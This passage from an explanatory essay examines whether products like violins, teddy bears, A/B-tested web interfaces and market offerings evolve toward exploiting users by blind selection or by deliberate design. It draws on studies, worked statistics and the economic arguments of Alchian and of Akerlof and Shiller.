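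Stewart Pollens, an expert on historical violins, called the theory of accidental errors spurious in *The Strad*, a magazine about string instruments. He wrote that Cremonese makers followed strict rules of proportion for the shape, size and placement of f-holes, and that Stradivari used drafting instruments and templates. He believed that Guarneri del Gesù intentionally departed from the norm when he cut long, open holes in his last years. He also objected that these few eccentric violins skew the graph of f-hole length, which ends with Guarneri's death. He argued that the average length would fall back if the graph included later makers and other families.

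Pollens's remark about templates is more damaging than it looks because it affects the length of a generation. If makers traced each hole from a template, errors accumulated only when someone made a new template, not with each violin. If a workshop renewed its templates every 20 years, the higher threshold would drop to 0.1 percent a year, and the observed 0.16 percent would exceed it. Pollens gives no figure for how long templates lasted, so it is hard to tell whether the Cremonese makers were above the threshold.

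Some of Pollens's other evidence is weaker. In his talk *When Science Goes Bad*, Pollens (2015) described taping over part of a violin's f-holes to shorten them by 30 percent, then plucking the open E string and measuring no change in volume. But the E string sounds at 659 hertz, while Nia and colleagues made their claim about the resonance near 290 hertz, where Pollens concedes that f-hole length may matter. The test does support his broader point that power at one resonance is only a small part of how a violin sounds.

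### What a rate of change can show about intent

In the violin test, if a product changes much faster than copying errors allow, errors alone probably didn't change it, provided that the estimates of error and generation length are right. If it changes slowly, errors may have been enough, but somebody may still have planned every step. Nia and colleagues acknowledge that their results also fit small planned changes about the same size as the errors.

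A careful designer can even be slower than a blind search. In the model, makers who copy the best seller raise the intensity by 0.077 each round and overtake a designer who deliberately raises it by 0.05. Designers have good reasons to be careful. Pollens thinks Savart's and Chanot's violins failed because of how their sound holes looked. If so, even a maker who knew exactly why long holes worked would have had to lengthen them gradually to avoid putting off buyers.

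A fast change doesn't prove that the maker understood the product either. Savart and Chanot clearly planned their sound holes, but by the team's measure they were wrong about what would work. Intending to change a product is different from knowing what the change will do, and both are different from wanting to profit at a user's expense.

The rate is evidence about where variants come from, but selection is blind when people don't know why some variants succeed. Suppose Guarneri lengthened his f-holes on purpose, out of curiosity or taste. If players then preferred those violins and nobody could say why, the selection was still blind. Nicholas Makris, who led the study, told MIT that violin makers certainly knew which instruments were better to copy, but that "we can't say" whether they understood the advantage of a slender hole.

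Several features of the violin changed together, but this is only weak evidence that makers understood the design. As the f-holes grew, the bodies grew too, which kept the lowest resonance within a semitone of the usual pitch. Makers who simply rejected violins that sounded off pitch would have produced the same result as makers who understood how the two dimensions interact.

### Teddy bears and the people who choose them

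A violin that sounds fuller presumably serves its player, so its history is one of selection without obvious overshoot. Teddy bears are closer to the superstimuli of the gull experiments. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that features of babies such as a large head, a high forehead, big low-set eyes and round cheeks prompt adults to care for them, and that dolls can have the same effect. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould later reported that Mickey Mouse had grown more babyish over the years.

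Hinde and Barden (1985) considered such a correlation unconvincing by itself, but more plausible if an "unrelated species" had evolved in parallel. For this comparison they used teddy bears from an exhibition at the Cambridge Folk Museum. The oldest bear, from 1903, had a low forehead and a long snout. Across the 15 bears they measured, foreheads became larger and snouts shorter over the century.

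Morris, Reddy and Bunting (1995), in *The survival of the cutest*, doubted that young children, the obvious selectors of teddy bears, would want a toy that needs looking after. They offered bears to children aged four, six and eight. The two older groups preferred bears with baby features, but the four-year-olds did not. According to East Carolina University's *Selection for Infantile Characteristics in Teddy Bears*, the older children chose babyish bears by 41 to 13, while the four-year-olds chose adult-looking ones by 17 to 7. The second result is too weak to establish a preference for adult features, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in sixteen tries. But it gives no sign that four-year-olds drove the change toward babyish bears, and Morris and colleagues concluded that young children had not.

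Another experiment found no significant difference between age groups. In a study based on a 1989 thesis, Manzer and Harrington (2002), in *Infantile Features, Human Preferences, and the Evolution of the Teddy Bear*, showed 504 people aged 3 to 58 two bears each and asked which they liked better. The four bears in the study were identical except for a long or short snout and a high or low forehead. The bear with both babyish features won 78 percent of its comparisons, and the one with neither won 25 percent. The study could easily have missed a difference confined to the youngest children, because with seven age groups and six pairs of bears, few of them saw any one pair.

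Buyers can select for a feature they don't notice. When people explained their preferences, they mentioned the snout 136 times, the eyes 8 times and the forehead once. Yet when two bears differed only in the forehead, people significantly preferred the one with the higher forehead. A toymaker who relied on customers' explanations would have shortened snouts and left foreheads alone, while one who copied the best sellers would have raised foreheads without knowing why.

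Toymakers may have had some idea of what made their products appealing. Barrett writes that toy manufacturers are "well aware of what's cute". Hinde and Barden also thought that the creators of such figures know which traits are being selected. Borredon, Bulamac and colleagues (2025) quote that remark in *Did Teddy Bears Culturally Evolve to Be Cuter?* and add that Disney's designers considered the height of the forehead "very important". However, these statements are about designers in general and don't establish what any toymaker knew in 1920.

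Borredon and colleagues also checked whether the bears had really changed. They collected pictures of 250 bears made by eight manufacturers between the 1900s and the 1980s. They registered their methods in advance, along with their predictions that foreheads would rise, eyes would grow and heads would become rounder. Foreheads did rise, as the eyes moved on average from above the middle of the face to below it, and the trend remained when the team removed the brand with the steepest rise. Eye size and head roundness did not change significantly.

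Even for foreheads, the trend was much weaker than in the first study. The rank correlation between a bear's date and its forehead height was 0.25, compared with 0.59 among the 15 museum bears. The team suspects that the exhibition favored attractive bears, especially among the recent ones, because there were more of those to choose from. The team's own sample has a similar problem because it consists largely of bears that somebody thought worth keeping or photographing. Owners who threw out ugly bears were also selecting, but their choices did not affect what factories made next.

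The unchanged features are hard to interpret. Borredon and colleagues suggest that roundness may have reached a "sweet spot" early on, which would be the point where the climb stops in the model. But a feature would also stay the same if it never affected sales, or if the materials or sewing methods held it in place. Comparing toy bears with real bears, as the team proposes, would show whether the toys' heads were already exaggerated at the start, but not whether buyers preferred exactly that amount of exaggeration. Testing that would require offering people bears with rounder and less round heads, as Manzer and Harrington did with snouts and foreheads.

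The violin test would also be hard to apply here. A factory makes small errors when it sews thousands of bears from one pattern, but a designer draws the next pattern deliberately. Some manufacturers reissued old designs under new names, which makes the length of a generation unclear. The forehead's slow rise could have come from designers who studied babies' faces, or from designers who tried a new face every few years and kept whichever sold.

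Nothing in these studies suggests that a cuter bear harms anyone, so the high forehead may be a superstimulus without any overshoot. But adults buy most of the bears that go to small children, so sales depend mainly on what appeals to parents, even though the child is the one who benefits. Sales figures therefore don't show whether a four-year-old would have preferred the long snout.

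## A/B testing as selection toward a chosen metric

A toymaker who copies last year's best-selling bear can't be sure whether the bear sold because of its face or its price. An A/B test largely solves this problem by giving two randomly chosen groups different versions of a product over the same days. Prices, seasons and news affect both groups alike, so a large difference in behavior most likely comes from the difference between the versions.

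The statistician R. A. Fisher described the method behind A/B testing in a 1925 book and used it to compare fertilizers on farm plots. Google ran its first A/B test in 2000 to decide how many search results to show (Gilbert, 2024, *A/B Testing Gets an Upgrade for the Digital Age*). For *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected industry knowledge at a workshop with 26 experts, most from online platforms. They report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year.

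### From idea to launch

Suppose the team behind a news app wants more users to come back each day. A designer proposes putting the top story in the app's breakfast notification. The team builds this version, B, and keeps the current one as A. Before the test, they pick a metric, here the share of users who open the app the next day, and a threshold for the difference between A and B. Software then assigns each user to A or B at random. If B's improvement over A passes the threshold, everyone gets B, and it becomes the A of the next test.

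The team needs a threshold because luck alone makes any two groups differ a little. A common rule is to accept a difference only if a change with no effect would produce one that large in fewer than 5% of tests. The team also wants a good chance, usually 80%, of noticing an improvement that is real. Together these demands determine how many users the test needs. If the return rates are *p*_A and *p*_B, each group needs about

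*n* = 7.85 × [*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)] ÷ (*p*_B − *p*_A)²

users, where 7.85 follows from the 5% and the 80%. For a rise from 10.0% to 10.1%, this gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0908) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 1.4 million.

Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would take about 15,000 users per group. Detecting a rise to 10.05% would take 5.7 million, because halving the effect quadruples the number of users needed. An app with 2,000 users in each group could reliably detect only a rise to nearly 13% or more. Small companies can run A/B tests, but only very large ones can select for very small improvements.

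Small improvements compound because each test starts from the last winner. If a company launches forty changes and each raises its app's return rate by 0.5%, the rate grows by a factor of 1.005^40 ≈ 1.22, for example from 10% to 12.2%. The process is the same as in the copying model, except that a chosen metric replaces sales and employees' proposals replace copying errors. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that dozens of small changes a month together raised revenue per search on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, by 10% to 25% each year.

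A team that adds up its own test results will usually overestimate its total gain, though. With 1.4 million users per group, a real gain of 0.5% passes the threshold only about 29% of the time, mostly when chance has inflated the measured gain. The winning tests therefore show an average gain of about 0.9%. Compounded over forty such tests, that gives an apparent total gain of about 44%, twice the real one.

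### Launching without an explanation

A company can launch the winning version in an A/B test without knowing why it won or having expected it to win. In 2012, a Microsoft employee suggested lengthening the headlines of ads on Bing by adding the first line of the text below. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and it waited for more than six months until an engineer saw how little code it needed and tested it. Within hours, revenue was so high that it set off an alert meant to catch errors. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Kohavi, who headed experimentation at Microsoft, and Thomke write that it did not hurt the main measures of user experience. It was the most lucrative idea in Bing's history. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a book that Kohavi co-wrote, nobody had predicted this.

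Software companies often predict poorly which changes will help. At Google and Bing, only about 10% to 20% of experiments have positive results. Across Microsoft, a third of ideas help, a third do nothing and a third do harm. Microsoft spent more than $25 million on showing Facebook and Twitter content beside Bing's search results, with almost no effect on use or revenue. But slightly darker blues and greens in the text of the results helped people find what they wanted faster. Design experts doubted this, so Bing repeated the test with 32 million users and got similar results. Kohavi and Thomke put the value of the new colors at more than $10 million a year.

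These figures are good evidence that employees can't tell which ideas will win, but much weaker evidence that they understand nothing. Random edits to Bing's code would mostly break the page, so a success rate of 10% to 20% may reflect a lot of skill. Testers also look for explanations by checking which parts of a page drew the extra clicks, and the experts at the workshop agreed that decision-makers lose trust in a complicated metric when nobody can explain why it moved. Still, learning that people clicked more on the top ad does little to explain why the longer headline attracted them.

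Some changes pass an A/B test by luck. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work and 900 do nothing. About 80 of the working ideas pass, along with about 22 of the useless ones, since 2.5% of those will look like improvements by chance. More than a fifth of the launched changes then have no effect, and any theory about why users like those changes is wrong.

### Upworthy's headlines

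Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that became famous for clickbait, tested its headlines on visitors. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and Upworthy tested the most promising ones. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analyzed the tests that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. They registered their predictions before receiving the main data. They kept 12,448 of the 22,743 tests, excluding those with only one headline, in which Upworthy had usually varied the picture instead. The remaining tests covered 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views.

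The team counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story, so a grim subject could not explain the result. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would move the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%.

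The results for particular emotions only partly matched the predictions. Words expressing sadness drew more clicks and words expressing joy drew fewer, as expected. But words expressing fear drew fewer clicks, contrary to the prediction, and the result for anger was inconclusive.

The editors could hardly have learned the effect of a negative word from any one test. An average headline had about 3,800 views and 52 clicks. One more negative word adds about one click, while chance easily adds or removes seven. By the formula above, testing a single word would take about 2.1 million views for each headline. Robertson and colleagues could detect the effect only by pooling thousands of tests. Still, an editor who just published each test's winner was selecting weakly for negative words.

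The archive doesn't show whether any editor did so on purpose, because it contains headlines, views and clicks but no record of what editors thought. They may well have suspected that bad news attracts readers, since newsrooms had the saying "if it bleeds, it leads" long before A/B tests. But Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, and positive words were slightly more common than negative ones in the headlines it tested (2.83% and 2.62% of all words). Editors trying to exploit a taste for bad news would probably have used negative words more often.

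The study doesn't establish overshoot either. A click on a sad headline doesn't show whether the reader felt worse or regretted the visit, and the team makes no claim about readers' feelings. The study compares headlines within each test, which doesn't show that Upworthy's headlines became more negative over the years. Click rates were lower for later stories, perhaps because the style had lost its novelty.

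### What people still choose

A/B testing automates only the choice between A and B. People still choose the metric, the length of the test and the ideas to test, and they can overrule the result.

The choice of metric can matter more than all the ideas being tested. Bing's long-term goals were a larger share of all searches and more ad revenue. Showing worse results serves both goals for a while, because people who don't find what they want search again and click on more ads, but eventually they would switch to another search engine. Bing's executives and analysts therefore decided to aim for fewer queries per task and more tasks per user. This decision required a theory of why people search, which no test could have supplied.

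Other metrics leave it unclear whether a gain is good for anyone. When Microsoft made its MSN home page open Hotmail in a new tab, clicks on the home page rose by 8.9% in a test with about 900,000 British users. The home page stayed open in the old tab, so some people may have been glad to return to it, while others may have clicked only because it was there. Makers of chatbots face a similar problem. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), a paper on predicting the outcome of chatbot tests, measures success by whether a user returns within six hours. A user might return because the first answer helped or because it was wrong, and the paper warns that this product outcome doesn't measure whether a conversation was good for the person.

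An average can also hide how unevenly a change affects people. Suppose autoplay has no effect on 95 of 100 viewers and keeps the other five watching for an hour longer each night. The average rises by three minutes, just as it would if everyone had watched three minutes more, but the overshoot is confined to five people. Susan Athey, an economist who worked on Bing, told Gilbert that it is important to know whether a change helped some people and hurt others. Statisticians have developed methods for finding such groups, but companies have to choose to use them.

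Designers are most likely to apply their knowledge of users when they choose which ideas to test. If every proposal for the news app is a more insistent notification, the winner will be one too, and the person who wrote the proposals knew what they had in common. Using test data to pick the winner therefore doesn't rule out exploitative intent.

People overrule a test only when they have a reason to object. Opening links in a new tab was controversial because few sites did it, so in 2008 Microsoft released the change only in Britain. That judgment delayed the worldwide release until a test of the same kind, run two years later with 2.7 million Americans, gave similar results.

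### How tests produce manipulative interfaces

Shops have long known that urgency makes people buy, but that doesn't tell a web designer whether a countdown timer should start at 5 minutes or 15. Customers may panic and leave if the timer is too short, and feel no pressure if it is too long. An A/B test can find the best setting with a few lines of code. Some of these timers are fake, such as one the fashion retailer JustFab showed for an offer that stayed valid after time ran out. By 2020, deceptive timers had turned up on 140 shopping sites. In such cases, somebody intends the deception and uses the test to adjust its strength.

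A test can also produce deception that nobody intended. Suppose a search engine tests a smaller "Sponsored" label because a designer thinks the page looks cluttered. More people click on the ads because fewer people recognize them as ads. A team that judges the label by its click rate will launch it and may attribute the extra clicks to the tidier page. Anyone who asked why the smaller label won would soon suspect the real reason, and a team that launched it after that would, at best, have foreseen the deception without intending it.

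In a similar case around the start of 2020, Google changed the labels on its ads in a way that made them hard to tell from ordinary results, then withdrew the design after users and journalists complained. As with the two identical progress bars, we can't tell from the label's appearance what its designers wanted. Public anger got this change reversed because everyone could see it, but is less likely to stop a change that only the test's own data would reveal.

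### The quality ratchet

Most harmful changes are too small to cause an outcry or show up in a test. Suppose the news app asks 10,000 users in each group whether they are satisfied with it, and half say yes. The team blocks any change that lowers satisfaction by a statistically significant amount. Now suppose each winning change raises daily return by 0.5% and lowers satisfaction by 0.2 percentage points. A survey of this size can reliably detect a drop of about 2 points. It would flag a drop of 0.2 points only about one time in twenty, compared with one time in forty for a harmless change, so the team would block almost none of these changes.

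After forty launches, daily return is up by 22% and satisfaction has fallen from 50% to 42%, though each change passed the check. The losses accumulate unnoticed because the team compares each new version with the current one, which already contains all the earlier losses. The same survey would reveal the damage if the team used it to compare today's app with the one from forty launches ago. Some companies do this by keeping a group of users on an old version, though this is expensive and those users miss out on real improvements.

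Repeated A/B testing lowers quality only if the changes that raise the metric tend to lower quality. Early in a product's life, such changes may improve it instead. Fixing a crash, for example, brings people back and pleases them too. Once a team has used up the ideas that help both, the remaining ways to raise the metric are more likely to make the product worse for users. On the curves of appeal and benefit, this stage is the stretch between the two peaks. A metric that tracks only appeal doesn't show that the team has entered it.

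Bing kept small delays from adding up. Its engineers had deliberately slowed the site in a series of tests and found that every extra 100 milliseconds reduced revenue by 0.6%. Forty new features that each took 5 milliseconds would therefore have reduced revenue by about 1.2%, even if no single delay was noticeable. Bing held back any feature that slowed the response by more than a few milliseconds until the team had saved the time elsewhere. Delays are easy to measure, and Bing knew their effect on revenue, but few companies could put a monetary value on a small loss of trust or sleep.

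### Longer tests and fewer ads

Google's experience with ads is the best evidence that testing can also push a product back toward what users want. Showing more ads raises revenue immediately, but *Focus on the Long-term*, a 2022 blog post, explains that a page with more ads has to include worse ones. People gradually learn to ignore them. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 10% at once, while users slowly become 15% less likely to click, with half of that decline in the first six weeks. At the end of a two-week test, revenue is still up by 6.6%, so the team launches the ads. After about eight weeks the gain is gone, and in the long run revenue is 6.5% lower than before.

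*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this kind of learning. After the test, both groups saw identical pages for a period, so any difference that remained had to come from what users had learned during the test. Running a test for months isn't enough on its own, because seasons and other changes to the site can hide a slow effect.

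They also measured how users learned while the test was still running. One group saw the changed page every day. A second group, chosen anew each day from users who normally saw the old page, saw the changed page for that day only. Both groups saw the same page on any given day, so a difference in clicks reflected their past experience. Users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly.

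*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people who had seen relevant ads that led to good pages became more willing to click on ads, while those who had seen poor ones became less willing. Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear to account for each ad's long-term effect. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reported gains for both users and the business. To make these changes, Google only had to measure its own revenue over a longer period, not care more about its users.

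Few tests last long enough to find such effects. Most end within two weeks. Google's long studies usually took about three months each, so even Google had few to learn from. The industry defends short tests by arguing that longer ones rarely change the decision. In 200 tests at Netflix, a decision after two weeks would have matched a decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft could find no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

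But the exceptions occur where overshoot is most likely. Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality, attempts to extract more money from game players, and pricing. Facebook once removed some quality rules, including the one against clickbait, from the ranking shown to a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% within three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Two-week tests would have favored the clickbait and the trashy videos.

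A long test can also mislead a team that looks only at the users who stay. Suppose 100 users each spend an hour a week on an app. A new version drives ten of them away, and the other 90 still spend an hour each. Time per remaining user is unchanged, but total use has fallen by a tenth. Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, propose a way to count such losses. They warn that a change can look good at first and neutral later, yet produce less total value than the old version.

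Google's result also depends on users reacting to a worse product, and Facebook users barely do. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American users and hid most of the ads from some of them with a browser extension. That group saw 82% fewer ads but spent only 6% more time on Facebook, and the effect on use remained small after nineteen weeks. A company that saw these numbers would have little reason to show fewer ads, however long it ran the test.

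A long-run business metric detects a harm only if the harm makes users click less or leave. It can detect the harm from bad ads because people respond by ignoring them. But someone who stays up too late using an app every night, and regrets it, scores high on any measure of retention. For products that are harmful because people can't stop using them, a longer test may favor the harmful version even more strongly than a short one.

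### Tests that measure users' welfare

A company could test directly for effects on users' welfare, but outsiders seldom learn whether any company does. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that platforms rarely let academic researchers use their testing systems. The best-known exception is Meta's cooperation with scholars during the 2020 American election. Researchers who want to know how a product affects people therefore often have to alter it from outside or ask users what they think.

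What users say they prefer can differ from what they click on. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking showed users more emotional tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said that such tweets made them feel worse about that side. They did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected. If Twitter had used stated preference as its metric, the political part of the feed would probably have looked different.

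Economists often measure welfare by the payment people would want for giving up a product. In the Facebook experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Hiding ads did not change the amount. A separate experiment kept some Facebook users free of ads for nine years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* reports that the valuation among Americans was $52.90 without ads and $48.53 with them, but the uncertainty was large enough to include no difference. Both results suggest that ads do Facebook's users little harm, and so give no sign that Facebook shows far too many. However, the measure is less suited to compulsive use, because a heavy smoker might demand a lot of money to go without cigarettes for a month and still wish he had never started.

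Even a test that starts from concern for users can end up increasing engagement. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted people to use it less late at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted short videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. Users in the test group spent 14.75% more time on the platform at night than the comparison group, and 2.18% more overall.

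The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues favor the explanation that many of these users liked celebrity videos more than the recommendation system had estimated. The reminders produced new data on their tastes, and the system then showed them more celebrity videos. The researchers regard this as a better match between users and content. Whether it left users better off depends on how they slept and felt, which viewing records don't measure.

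## Whether competition makes exploitative intent unnecessary

Someone running an A/B test has to choose a metric. A market selects partly for profit whether or not anyone thinks about it, because a firm that keeps losing money eventually closes. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that economists can therefore predict which kinds of firm will prevail even if no firm knows what is profitable.

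### Survival without foresight

Economists usually assumed that firms maximize profits. Alchian thought that maximizing profits couldn't guide anyone facing an uncertain future. Each decision has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges for different decisions overlap. If one new flavor has a higher average profit but could lose a fortune, and another has a modest but safe profit, neither is "the maximum".

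A firm needs only to make a profit to survive, no matter how it does so. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still driving. They were lucky, though an observer might call them wise. If the gas stations moved to another road, the traffic would move there too, even though no traveler had changed course.

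This kind of selection changes which firms exist, not what any firm does. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says that he doesn't adjust his workforce. Firms that already used less labor have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm comes to use less labor. Similarly, the average snack could become harder to stop eating as the makers of plainer snacks closed, even if every snack maker could truthfully say that it never tried to make people overeat.

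Alchian wrote that motivation and foresight are sufficient for success but not necessary, though he did not claim that businesspeople lack aims. Firms also copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and some copy badly and discover something better by accident. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

Econlib's biography of Alchian summarizes him as saying that surviving firms, "by luck or by design", came close to maximizing profits. His own claim was weaker, because the market can select only from what firms try, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. He compared trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound because it would have to go down first. Blind copying gets stuck in the same way when a sales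 curve has two peaks.

A firm's long survival doesn't show that it did anything right. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A snack brand may likewise have lasted a century because of luck rather than its recipe.

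### The phishing equilibrium

Alchian studied which firms survive and did not address whether their customers are better off. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued that competition itself leads firms to exploit their customers. They define "phishing" as getting people to do things that benefit the phisher but not the target, and call the targets "phools".

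They begin with supermarket checkouts, in a passage that Strether (2015) quotes at length in *Angling for Dollars*, a review of the book. The lines are nearly equal in length because each new shopper joins the shortest one. Similarly, businesspeople take the best opportunities they see until no unusual profits are left, a state that economists call an equilibrium. Applied to human weakness, the argument has four premises:

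1. People have weaknesses that lead them to choose things that are bad for them.
2. Some of these weaknesses offer an unusual profit.
3. Someone takes every opportunity for unusual profit.
4. Firms that abstain lose ground to firms that don't.

In an interview with the IMF (2015), Akerlof said his idea came from a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman some 25 years earlier. Kahneman had told him that psychology studies people as machines prone to error, while economics assumes that nobody passes up a chance to profit. Akerlof combined the two and concluded that firms will exploit any weakness they can profit from.

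The first example in Akerlof and Shiller's book is Cinnabon, a chain that sells cinnamon rolls in airports and malls, where the smell reaches people walking past. They write that if Cinnabon hadn't done this, someone else would eventually have had a similar idea.

### What the sellers know

In The New York Review of Books, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes that Akerlof and Shiller attribute exploitation to market pressure more than to malice or greed. By their argument, malice is unnecessary because the desire to keep up with competitors is a sufficient motive for a seller to exploit customers.

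Sellers often know that they are exploiting a weakness. According to *Phishing for Phools*, Cinnabon carefully placed its outlets where people vulnerable to the smell would pass. Strether also found a 2013 slide in which Akerlof and Shiller define phishing as behavior by large organizations that is "designed to exploit" consumers' weaknesses. Such design involves exploitative intent, even if nobody wishes customers harm. The book's argument therefore leaves open whether sellers need to know about the weakness.

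In some passages, Akerlof and Shiller describe sellers who need less knowledge. A critical review from the Cato Institute quotes them as saying that phishermen "will keep trying until they find it", and that advertisers can use statistical tests to see what works. A seller who relies on such tests learns that an advertisement works, but not necessarily that it works by exploiting a weakness.

In his review for Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling writes that the book first presents phishing as a deliberate act but later applies the word to people who harm the economy as a by-product of something else. He points out that many of the banks that created risky mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis also kept some of them. If those banks deceived anyone, they seem to have deceived themselves as well.

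Alchian's argument can explain an exploitative product without assuming that its seller understood the weakness it exploits, if enough different products reach the market for one of them to exploit that weakness by chance. But Alchian distinguished the chance that a type of firm appears from the chance that it then survives. Competition mainly affects survival. A seller who understands a weakness makes an exploitative product much more likely to appear, especially if several of its features have to be right at once.

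### Who decides that a choice is a mistake

Kling doubts that Akerlof and Shiller have shown that people who buy cinnamon rolls are making a mistake. He writes that nobody confuses an iced roll with kale salad, and that in his experience most people who smell the rolls keep walking. He asks for an objective way to distinguish manipulating customers from giving them what they want, since without one a critic may only be expressing disgust at what other people eat.

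Akerlof and Shiller's own test is whether "NO ONE COULD POSSIBLY WANT" the result. Lung cancer clearly meets it, but the test is too strict for most overstimulating products. Many people could want a cinnamon roll, for example, including some who eat too many.

Judging people's choices by their own goals is more promising. Sunstein mentions health club members who choose expensive monthly contracts when paying per visit would save them a lot of money. They seem to be making a mistake even if they care only about money and exercise. A few may sign up to push themselves to go, so it would help to ask them later whether it worked. Similarly, researchers could ask snack buyers beforehand how much they want to eat and compare that with how much they eat.

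Competition will move makers of rolls toward the peak of appeal whether or not anybody can say where the peak of benefit is. Kling's objection affects only whether the result counts as overshoot.

### When customers come back

Firms can keep profiting from a customer weakness only if the customers they harm don't leave. Kling argues that in many markets competition, cultural norms and regulation together ensure that mostly decent firms survive. Otherwise, he writes, the smartest policy would be to avoid buying anything.

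The strength of this restraint depends on how often customers trace a harm to its cause. Suppose an honest seller earns $2 per visit and loses 10% of its customers after each visit for unrelated reasons. The average customer makes ten visits and brings in $20. An exploitative seller earns $3 per visit, but after each visit some customers who would otherwise have stayed realize that the product harms them and leave.

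| Share who notice and leave after each visit | Average visits | Earnings per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | $30.00 |
| 2% | 8.5 | $25.42 |
| 5.6% | 6.7 | $20.00 |
| 10% | 5.3 | $15.79 |

Honesty is more profitable than exploitation when more than about 5.6% of customers notice the harm each time. Below that rate, the exploitative version earns more even though it drives customers away. Users in Google's long-run ad experiments learned to ignore bad ads, but customers who can't give up a product may keep buying it even after they notice the harm, in which case the seller profits from harming them.

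A firm can also use up a good reputation. Akerlof told the IMF that credit rating agencies had built theirs over almost a century in which the companies seeking ratings wanted accurate ones and didn't leave over a low one. As finance became more competitive, agencies began to lose business when they gave low ratings. Sunstein adds that the agencies had started to charge investment banks for ratings, so they depended on the firms they judged. Investors kept trusting the ratings because earlier ones had been reliable. The case shows how competition can make exploitation more profitable when the people who are harmed aren't the ones choosing the supplier, although a credit rating isn't a superstimulus.

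### Profits that nobody takes

The premise that someone takes every profitable opportunity is the easiest to test, and it is false as stated. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although customers and competition vary widely from place to place. They estimate that this costs the median chain $16 million a year compared with the most profitable prices. They emphasize managerial inertia among the possible explanations.

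If large chains forgo that much profit by not charging more where people are less sensitive to price, they may also overlook weaknesses in their customers. A weakness that nobody has identified should be harder to find than a familiar pricing idea.

Defenders of the phishing equilibrium can draw a partial reply from the same study. Differences in average prices between chains are broadly consistent with the most profitable prices, so the chains get the overall level about right even though they miss the finer adjustments. Snack makers might likewise discover that sweeter snacks sell better without finding the most profitable sweetness for each town. Snacks are also easier to copy than a pricing system, since anyone can buy a bag and taste it. The reply supports a weaker premise, that firms eventually take large and visible opportunities. Taking those opportunities is enough to produce overshoot,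 though firms may not exploit every weakness.

### How quickly honest firms lose ground

Suppose that exploitative firms start with 1% of the market and that their sales grow 5% faster per period than everyone else's. The ratio of their sales to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each period. They reach half the market after

ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05 ≈ 94 periods.

If their sales grow 20% faster, they need about 25 periods. If each period is a year, a 5% advantage takes most of a century to have the same effect, and tastes, prices and laws will probably change long before then. Even after that, honest firms may survive. Alchian's condition for survival is making a profit, not making the highest profit in the industry, so a firm that abstains can last as long as it covers its costs.

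Exploitative products spread much faster if firms also copy each other. Suppose that each honest firm looks at one competitor per period, chosen at random with probability proportional to size, and that one in five of those that see an exploitative product switch to it. With the 5% growth advantage, exploitative firms reach half the market in about 20 periods instead of 94. Without the growth advantage, copying alone would take about 25 periods.

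But the takeover is slower if firms don't know which feature to copy. Suppose a product has ten features, only one of which makes it hard to resist, and each imitator adopts one feature at random. Then only one imitator in ten gets the right one. Of the honest firms that see an exploitative product, one in fifty now copies it successfully instead of one in five, and the takeover takes about 67 periods. It is much faster if imitators can tell which feature sells. They don't have to know why it sells, and they need even less insight if they can copy the whole product.

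### When honesty pays

These calculations assume that exploitative firms keep their advantage as they become more common. *Phorced to phish* (D’Qrill and Hendricks, 2018) examines phishing with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread according to their success. It concludes that honest traders can have the advantage in some circumstances. This could happen, for example, if buyers who have encountered too many tricks become suspicious of every seller and will pay more to one they can trust.

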